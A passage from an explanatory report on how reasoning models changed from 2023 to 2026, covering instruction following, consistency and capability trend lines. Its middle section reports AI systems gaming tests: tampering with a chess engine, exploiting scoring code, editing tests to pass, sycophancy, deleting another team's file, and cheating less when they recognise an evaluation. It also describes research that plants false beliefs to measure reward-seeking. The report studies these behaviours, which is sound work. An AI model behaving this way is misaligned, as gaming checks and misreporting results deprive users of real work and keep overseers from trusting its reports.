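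The table also shows models reasoning too little. Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning can't be turned off, but at low effort it used no thinking tokens on these questions, and its stricter score was 20 points lower than at high effort. GPT-6.2 Astra lost 18 points when it reasoned for 14 tokens instead of 204. A question that is easy for a person can still require some reasoning from a model, and a model that reasons less whenever a question looks simple will get some of these wrong.

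### Following instructions

Users often attach conditions to a request, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. R1-Zero became worse at following them, but this doesn't show how much of the loss remains in a finished product.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found that reasoning came with slightly lower scores in two matched pairs on IF-Eval and on ComplexBench, which combines several dependent conditions in one request. Turning on thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered its score by 0.4 points on IF-Eval and 0.8 points on ComplexBench. R1 scored 1.9 and 0.1 points below V3, though those two models also differ in the rest of their training.

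Scores fell much more when Li and colleagues told ordinary models to reason step by step before answering. On IF-Eval, 13 of 14 models scored lower, and Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. When reasoning, the models tended to focus on content and neglect simple conditions, or they added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a reply that was supposed to contain only another language. Reasoning did help with some mechanical requirements, including valid formatting and using the letter q six times.

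Li and colleagues tried four remedies. The most dependable was a separate classifier that predicted whether a request needed reasoning and turned reasoning off if it didn't. This brought Llama 3 8B's score back up to 69.7%, still below its score without reasoning. Asking a model to review its draft against the instructions worked better for some stronger models, and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 90.2% to 92.1%.

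The best evidence for the effect of the training itself comes from *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, by Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025). Their benchmark, MathIF, attaches one to three conditions to each of 420 mathematics problems, and a program checks whether the response meets them. They trained base models in several ways. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent.

| Training | Met every condition | Mathematics accuracy |
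|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| Imitating reasoning examples | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| The same, with a small reward for marking off the reasoning | 14.5 | 24.8 |

In one base model, every training method raised mathematics scores but lowered instruction-following scores, by as much as half. The other three base models lost at most about two points on instruction following, or nine of 420 problems. All four started with very low instruction-following scores because they had no instruction tuning, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a well-trained chat model would lose.

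The length of the reasoning seems to be part of the cause. Fu and colleagues trained a small distilled model under two limits on answer length. Its score for meeting every condition rose from 17.1% to 19.1% with a limit of 1,000 tokens, but fell from 17.1% to 14.3% with a limit of 8,000. Its mathematics score fell from 36.1% to 28.7% with the shorter limit and rose to 39.8% with the longer one. One explanation is that long reasoning puts thousands of tokens between the instruction and the answer, and the model gives the instruction less weight.

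Fu and colleagues tested this by repeating the conditions at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B then met every condition on 59.3% of problems, up from 43.8%, but its mathematics accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Repeating the conditions is a simple fix for users who care more about the format than the solution.

The conflict between reasoning and following instructions no longer looks general. Humanity's First Exam includes 13 groups of questions that test whether models follow strict formatting rules or prohibitions. Averaged over 18 models, the stricter score on these questions was 28.5 points higher at high reasoning effort than at low effort, one of the largest gains in any category. The questions differ from those in IF-Eval and MathIF, but models of late 2026 evidently use at least some of their reasoning to check that they have met the conditions.

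### Asking for step-by-step work

In 2022, asking a model to think step by step could quadruple its score on school word problems, but the benefit was never universal. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) found that such prompts did not raise GPT-4's accuracy on the abstract reasoning tasks where they were tested.

OpenAI reversed the advice for reasoning models. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's documentation advised against using chain-of-thought prompts with o1 because the model already reasons internally, and The Decoder later described the same advice for the whole o-series. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends stating the desired outcome and leaving out step-by-step directions unless the exact process matters.

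The shrinking benefit of chain-of-thought can mislead readers about how much the reasoning steps contribute. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, point out that researchers measure the gain against a direct answer, but many models write out their working even when asked for only the answer. Nothing prevented this in 16 of 20 published comparisons. When 29 open models were told to show no working, they still answered at length a third of the time.

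The difference is large for strong models. The most accurate of the 36 models that Ariel and colleagues tested, a commercial one with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 points from step-by-step prompting compared with when it was asked to answer directly, and 16.0 points compared with when it was forced to. Written steps still improved its accuracy considerably, but the prompt now added little because the model was already writing them without it.

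In about one in five pairs of models, the choice of baseline also changed which model gained more. This choice matters more now that researchers can no longer turn off reasoning in flagship models to get a simple direct answer.

### The same question, asked again

A model that is right 97% of the time on easy questions may still be a poor choice for a process that runs unattended thousands of times a day. Kelly and colleagues designed their stricter score to measure this. They collected six answers to each question and calculated the chance that four picked at random are all correct. If c of the six are correct, that chance is

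C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that gets a question right five times out of six has a single-try accuracy of 83% on it, but only a 33% chance of four correct answers in a row. Multiplying the results for a question and its three variants gives the score for the group. The variants change names, order or layout and keep the task the same.

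The five best of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the stricter test. Six of the others scored below 60%. GPT-6 Luna, a small, fast model, was right three quarters of the time on a single try and passed the stricter test for about a quarter of the groups.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got nearly every question either always right or always wrong. Its chance of at least one correct answer in four tries was 97.9%, and its chance of four out of four was 97.5%. Its single-try accuracy was 97.8%, so if its errors had fallen at random, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row only 70% of the time. It actually did so 92.4% of the time. Its remaining inconsistency was between close variants of a task. It could solve three versions and fail the fourth every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and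 half from questions it sometimes got right.

Different models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors. A small change in wording or layout can evidently make a task hard for models in general, even if a person would not notice it.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Most were misjudged positions and miscounted objects, and more reasoning did little to reduce them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its stricter score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. The average gain across models for counting objects was 1.9 points. A model can catch a slip in a calculation by rereading its earlier steps, but more reasoning probably cannot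 recover a detail that it misread in the image.

Another 8% of the wrong answers came from solving the familiar version of a puzzle whose key detail had changed, or from accepting a false premise. o3 had similar trouble with the birthday question a year earlier.

The scores exaggerate how often these models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly during development. A single person working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right. No one was asked the questions again or given the variants, so there is no human figure for the stricter score.

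No comparable measurement seems to exist for the models of 2023. Kelly and colleagues tested none of them, and they know of no earlier benchmark that combined repeated questions with close variants on basic tasks. Models of that generation changed their answers easily when Huang and colleagues prompted them to review their work, but asking a model to look for problems is a different test from asking it the same question twice.

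Matched comparisons are better evidence that consistency has improved. With no thinking tokens, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 55.0% on a single try and 8.0% on the stricter measure. At high effort it scored 83.8% and 44.7%. Yue and colleagues' repeated-sampling results also suggest an improvement, since most of the gain came from solving already solvable problems more regularly. Consistency may be improving more slowly on longer tasks. Kelly and colleagues cite Rabanser and colleagues (2026), who found that AI agents' consistency between runs had improved more slowly than their accuracy.

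## Gaming the test: reward hacking in chess and coding

A verifiable reward measures only what its rule checks. A coding task may ask for a program that sorts customer records, but the rule can check only whether the program passes certain tests, and a program might pass them without sorting anything. *Reward hacking* is scoring well on a task by exploiting its scoring rule instead of doing what was intended. Researchers also use the term for models that cheat on a test after training, when there is no reward, because training may have rewarded the habit of cheating this way.

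### Chess against a stronger opponent

Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, produced the best-known example in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025). They told language models to win a game of chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any of them. The models played through a computer's command line, which also let them tamper with the game, though the instructions did not suggest doing so.

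OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with 45 of its 122 games, or 37%, and won seven games that way. DeepSeek's R1 tried in about 11% of its 74 games and never succeeded. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, tried only after the researchers added a hint that normal play would not work. In a revised version of the paper, o3 also often tampered without a hint.

These samples are large enough to distinguish the two reasoning models' rates. The 95% confidence intervals are about 29% to 46% for o1-preview and about 6% to 20% for R1. The evidence about reasoning training is less direct. GPT-4o and o1-preview are close to a matched pair if o1-preview was built from GPT-4o, as Valmeekam and colleagues guessed, but OpenAI has never confirmed this. GPT-4o could attempt to tamper with the game when given the hint, but unlike o1-preview, it did not try unprompted.

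The instructions in the coding experiments often explicitly ruled out the shortcut. This makes the results less open to an objection someone could raise about the chess experiments, that the models were told to win but not to play fair.

### METR's findings on o3

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found reward hacking while testing models on programming and AI research. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR saw similar behaviour in o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and thinks it may have missed many cases.

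The models could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which may explain much of the difference. Access to the program made it easier to exploit and may have drawn the models' attention to that possibility. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and METR ran them with different software around the model.

o3 could often recognise that it was cheating. After it had produced one such plan, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its hack was what the user wanted. METR also added instructions to one task, such as not to cheat or to solve it in the intended way, and ran each version 20 times. The additions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to hack in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real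 consequences, although METR concedes that the scenario probably looked contrived.

People who took the same tests had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way. But they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and a few did.

### Coding tasks with no honest solution

It is often hard to tell whether a high score comes from a clever solution or a hack. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by making the tasks impossible. They took existing programming problems and changed the tests to contradict the written description. In one problem, the correct function returns 2 for a certain input, but the altered test requires 3. They told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by disobeying. The share of tasks passed is therefore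 the cheating rate, and the ideal score is zero.

The benchmark uses 349 repairs to real open-source software from a test called SWE-bench and 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each set comes in two versions. In the "one-off" version, a single expected result is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, two tests contradict each other, so no consistent program could pass both.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting repairs and o3 on 49%, while GPT-4.1, which had no reasoning training, rarely cheated on them. GPT-5 cheated on only three of the 103 one-off contest problems (2.9%).

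The models had tools such as a text editor for the software repairs but none for the contest problems. Giving them tools for the contest problems raised the cheating rate for most models, even where it lowered their scores on the original, solvable problems. Zhong and colleagues suspect that developers do much of their training in settings with tools, which would make the models more inclined to cheat in similar settings. METR similarly argues that its own tests probably resemble the environments where models learn to get high scores more than those where they learn to follow instructions.

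The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under the loosest prompt to 1% under the strictest, and o3's fell from above 85% to 33%. Every prompt banned changing the tests, but the strictest also told the model to stop and explain the problem if a test was wrong. On the software repairs, Zhong and colleagues let the models end the task by flagging it for a person. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting version fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less.

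METR's instructions hardly changed o3's behaviour, but they mostly told o3 what not to do, while the most effective changes in ImpossibleBench offered an acceptable way to give up. This may explain part of the difference between the results, as may the different tasks. If the option to stop matters, some of the cheating has the same cause as guessing on factual questions, since a reward for correct results gives a model nothing for a justified refusal to produce one.

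A model may pass a test that conflicts with its instructions without meaning to cheat. Claude Opus 4.1 once wrote code that contradicted its task but matched a faulty test, and said this kept the software compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the request.

### Cheating rates in 2026

By mid-2026, reward hacking was frequent enough to make some of METR's measurements almost meaningless. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run with the same software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the runs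 with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

Some later models cheat much less. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, gives the share of runs in which a model cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and reports that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in shared file storage, and the agent deleted a large file that another team was still using.

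The lowest cheating rates may partly depend on whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In November 2026, the blogger peralice reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a benchmark still in development. Claude Opus 5.5 had the next lowest rate, at about 30%. On one of the few tasks where Fable 5.2 often cheated, adding a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut its rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw in a separate programming test that was not designed as a trap.

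### Flattery, the 2023 counterpart

The 2023 models gamed human raters rather than tests. Their typical fault was *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested, including GPT-4. The assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned correct answers when the user questioned them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged. The researchers also analysed human ratings and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer a rater preferred.

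A small preference among raters is enough to create this incentive. If raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, the formula for reward models gives agreement a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose the question is hard to check, so raters prefer a correct answer to an equally agreeable wrong one only 55% of the time. The bonus for correctness is then about 0.20. A wrong answer that agrees with the user therefore gets a higher reward than a correct one that doesn't, and reinforcement learning moves the model towards agreement.

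A rule that compares an answer with a reference answer or runs a program against tests gives no credit for agreeing with the user, but it gives full credit for anything that passes, including a hack. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task under GRPO, and the only one that passes does so by exploiting a flaw in the tests. That attempt gets an advantage of about +3.87, the same as an honest solution would have got. An attempt that correctly reports that the tests are faulty gets about −0.26, the same as a program that doesn't work. If eight honest attempts also pass, the hack's advantage falls to about +0.88. GRPO therefore reinforces a hack most strongly on problems that the model can rarely or never solve honestly.

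Both kinds of gaming still occur, because developers use both kinds of reward. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it strikingly flattering. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. DeepSeek's R1 also learned to exploit its preference scores. METR expects something similar wherever any kind of judge gives the reward, since a model can learn to convince the judge that its answer is good instead of doing what the user wanted.

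Reward hacking is much older than language models. Zhong and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which a program evolved ways to land an aircraft and got a perfect score through an error in the flight simulator. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program by reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It learned to circle in a lagoon and collect points instead of finishing the race. METR points out that this program had no knowledge of what its designers intended, whereas o3 could often identify its hack as something the user did not want.

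### Four stages of one o3 training run

Comparisons between finished models can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the hacking, because the models differ in too many ways. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception and related behaviour in AI systems, therefore compared versions of o3 from four stages of a single training run. They measured *reward-seeking* rather than reward hacking itself. Reward-seeking is the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by the grader, the process that scores its answers.

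Reward hacking and reward-seeking can occur separately. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the racing boat as an example of reward hacking without reward-seeking, since the program had no concept of a reward. His example of reward-seeking without reward hacking is a model that could write code that passes only the exact tests, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice.

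Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the grader and the developer normally want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by giving models false beliefs:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might prefer single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership double ones.
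2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on a set with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks, with no mention of the documents, and compared how often each used single quotation marks.

If the first copy uses them more often than the second, the model tends to side with the grader. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the copies cannot imitate an example. Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but it often failed for the model trained to please users.

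They then tested three such choices of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. They retrained 36 copies for each of the four stages of the o3 run. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the copies' tendency to side with the grader grew from the early stages to the late ones, whichever authority opposed it. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The growing tendency to side with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

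In another experiment, the documents made honesty conflict with completing the task. The models first had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then faced a coding task they could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often they broke the promise, in per cent.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
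|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late version broke the promise about as often before it had read any of the documents, so the 87% does not mean that the false belief made it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty lowered its rate to 9%. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate, perhaps because they all discuss honesty at length. The late version's behaviour thus depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. The difference between the two versions was also large in a second test, which tempted them to falsify a report.

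Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. They also checked whether later versions had learned the documents better, or had more chances to recall them because they reasoned for longer, but neither explained the results. The evidence that this run made o3 more reward-seeking is therefore fairly strong. But the run had no safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently. The experiment also doesn't compare o3 with a model that had no reinforcement learning, because even the early version had some.

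Another result links reward-seeking to reward hacking. Højmark and colleagues tested two open models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained to hack. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The main result may not hold for every training run. The blogger vigji applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with versions available from before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, December 2026). This was one person's course project, and Olmo's developers probably used far less reinforcement learning than OpenAI did for o3, so both results could be right.

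### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Mathematical models may help explain why training runs differ. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL*, a separate toy model, presents the hypothesis that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training is more varied.

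To see why, suppose a training run has 10,000 updates spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced in 1,000 updates. If there are 1,000 kinds of task instead, the same trick can be reinforced in only 10. The habit of working out what the grader rewards can help on any task, so it can be reinforced in all 10,000 updates in both cases.

In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates. The boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. A model that almost never thinks about its grader may therefore still learn to do so if its training is varied enough.

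Like reward-seeking, sincerely trying to do what the user asked works across many kinds of task, so variety alone doesn't determine which strategy a model learns. Both earn the same reward when the scoring rule is accurate, but reward-seeking earns more when the rule is flawed. The number of training tasks with flawed scoring rules should therefore matter as well as the variety of tasks.

### Do more capable models just find more exploits?

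A simpler explanation is that reasoning models hack more because they are better at it. Exploiting a scoring program takes skill, and a 2023 model might have missed most of the opportunities. ImpossibleBench gives this some support, since the models that did best on the original tasks generally also cheated most on the impossible versions. The models also cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easy, perhaps because even a hack requires some understanding of the code.

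Ability cannot be the whole explanation, however. GPT-5's cheating rate in ImpossibleBench differed by 91 percentage points between the loosest and strictest prompts, though the model was equally capable under both. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more capable than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet but cheated less. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models of late 2026 and has the lowest rate on Gray Swan's test.

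The o3 experiment is the best evidence against the simpler explanation. Later versions of o3 followed the grader's preference between single and double quotation marks more often, even though choosing between them takes no skill. Greater ability probably gives a model more ways to cheat, while its training and instructions determine how often it uses them.

This does not show how much of the hacking in finished products comes from reasoning training. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The models that passed impossible tests behaved similarly, but nobody has shown that reasoning training caused Claude's actions.

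## Did progress speed up? The trend lines from 2023 to 2026

Reasoning models check their work, solve longer problems and game their tests in ways that 2023 models rarely did. Whether this counts as a discontinuity depends partly on which of three things people mean by the word. It can mean a one-off jump in capability, after which progress continues at its old rate. It can mean a lasting increase in the rate of progress. It can also mean a new kind of behaviour, which may appear without either of the other two.

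Suppose the best model's score on some scale has been rising by 6 points a year. A one-off jump of 5 points puts models 5 points, or ten months, ahead of the old trend, and that lead stays constant. If the rate rises to 14 points a year instead, the lead grows from 8 points after one year to 24 after three. Trend lines can show either change, but they can't show a new kind of behaviour, because a score doesn't record how the model achieved it.

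### One score from many benchmarks

No single test works well for the whole period. GPT-4 scores near zero on a test hard enough for the models of 2026, and many tests from 2023 are now too easy to distinguish the leading models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The index relies on item response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimate the ability of whoever takes a test and the difficulty of its questions at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics questions. The chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

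1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

where θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a_j is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and a model one unit above it has a 73% chance. A program searches for the values that best fit all the results together. Two models can then share a scale without having taken the same tests, provided that other models link those tests.

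The ECI's units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It normally requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

### Fourteen points a year against six

Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, using data from 1 September 2026 and including only models that set a new record for their group on release. The reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning models by 6. The table shows some of the models used to fit each line.

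| Model | Release | Group | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Other | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | Other | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Other | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Reasoning | 136.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | Other | 134.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Reasoning | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Other | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Reasoning | 147.1 |
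| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Reasoning | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Reasoning | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Reasoning | 162.5 |

The reasoning line also starts higher. It begins at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, while the other line is at about 132.6 on that date. The 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

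The slower line ends in February 2025 because Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. This simplification means the lines don't show how fast ordinary models would have improved since then. One clue is GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 without reasoning training. It scored 137.5, about a point above where the slower line would have been if it had continued. OpenAI's o3, released two days later, scored almost 10 points more.

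The slower line also starts just before an unusually flat year, since Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-4 had eleven months earlier. In a previous analysis that included models back to December 2021, Epoch AI found that scores rose by 8.3 points a year before the change and 15.5 after it. By that estimate, progress became almost twice as fast (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1 times).

### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

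Unlike the ECI, which has no everyday unit, METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in hours and minutes of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure.

METR pays skilled people to attempt its tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate. Models then attempt each task several times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the curve that METR fits to each model's results, which can be written as

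chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, 50% for a one-hour task and 20% for a four-hour task.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from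 people new to the project, so someone experienced with it might finish a two-hour task much sooner.

### From three and a half minutes to five hours

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* puts GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. The table shows how many days the best horizon took to double, depending on where the trend starts.

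| Trend starts in | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17 times |

For models released before 2023, the first row uses the original estimates in both columns. The growth per year follows from the doubling time, so doubling every 89 days gives a factor of 2^(365/89), or about 17.

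Some of the acceleration in the new figures comes from the change of tasks. With the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend between them steeper. But the original tasks also show faster growth since 2024, so the new tasks do not account for all of the acceleration.

Growth rates measured over short periods are unstable. Ryan Greenblatt calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) that horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster, but that a large expansion of reinforcement learning had not produced any very large jumps. Five months later, METR's estimate, which used newer models and different starting dates, made the acceleration look much greater.

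### When the tasks ran out

By early 2026, the best models were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, lowered the estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

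The set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them. A few unusual results can therefore change the estimate a lot. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower them by up to a further 35%.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's results the next month had the same problem to an extreme degree, and they depended heavily on how METR counted cheating.

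The growth rate is more dependable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but it would change old and new horizons by the same factor, so the doubling time would stay the same. An error that affected only the hard tasks could still change the trend. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent horizons would be too low. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

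### Eight curves on four measures

A curve with more adjustable numbers can fit past results better without revealing anything about the real trend. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI therefore judged curves by how well they predicted models they had not yet been fitted to. The test worked as follows:

1. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date.
2. It used the curve to predict later results and measured the errors, giving most weight to the next six months.
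3. It added the next result to the data and repeated the process.

Epoch AI considered eight candidate trends. One was a single straight line, another was a pair of independent lines for reasoning models and other models, and a third was a line that could bend once, wherever that best fit the data. The other five were smooth curves on which progress gradually accelerates, including an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI used the logarithm of time horizons, so a straight line for that measure means a constant doubling time.

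| Measure | What it covers | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | Separate lines |
| METR time horizon | Software tasks | Separate lines |
| Mathematics index | Several mathematics benchmarks | Separate lines |
| WeirdML V2 index | Programming with five attempts and no outside tools | One straight line |

On the first three measures, reasoning models showed a jump in level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. The main conclusions held when Epoch AI selected the models in other ways, such as by using only the numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

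This is good evidence of acceleration but weaker evidence of a sharp break. On each individual measure, several of the smooth curves did almost as well as the separate lines, and a smooth curve has no jump or date at which the trend changed. The three measures also aren't independent evidence, because they all draw heavily on mathematics and programming.

WeirdML may have shown no break because developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks that allow so few attempts and no tools. If so, the faster trend depends on what developers train for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

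Even a clear break in the trend would not show that reasoning training caused it. Epoch AI notes that developers started using more reinforcement learning and more test-time compute in the same few months that models began to write long reasoning. Trend lines cannot separate the effects of changes that happened together, so matched pairs are better evidence of cause.

### A bend before the first reasoning model

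If reasoning models caused the acceleration, it should have begun in or after September 2024, when o1-preview was released. In the analysis that went back to 2021, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the record ECI scores and tested 5,000 possible dates for the point where they meet. The best fit was 8 April 2024, five months before the release. The entire 90% interval, from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, also came before the release.

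METR's data are inconclusive. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizons became about 40% faster in October 2024, the month after o1-preview was released, but other fits to the horizons put the change in the spring.

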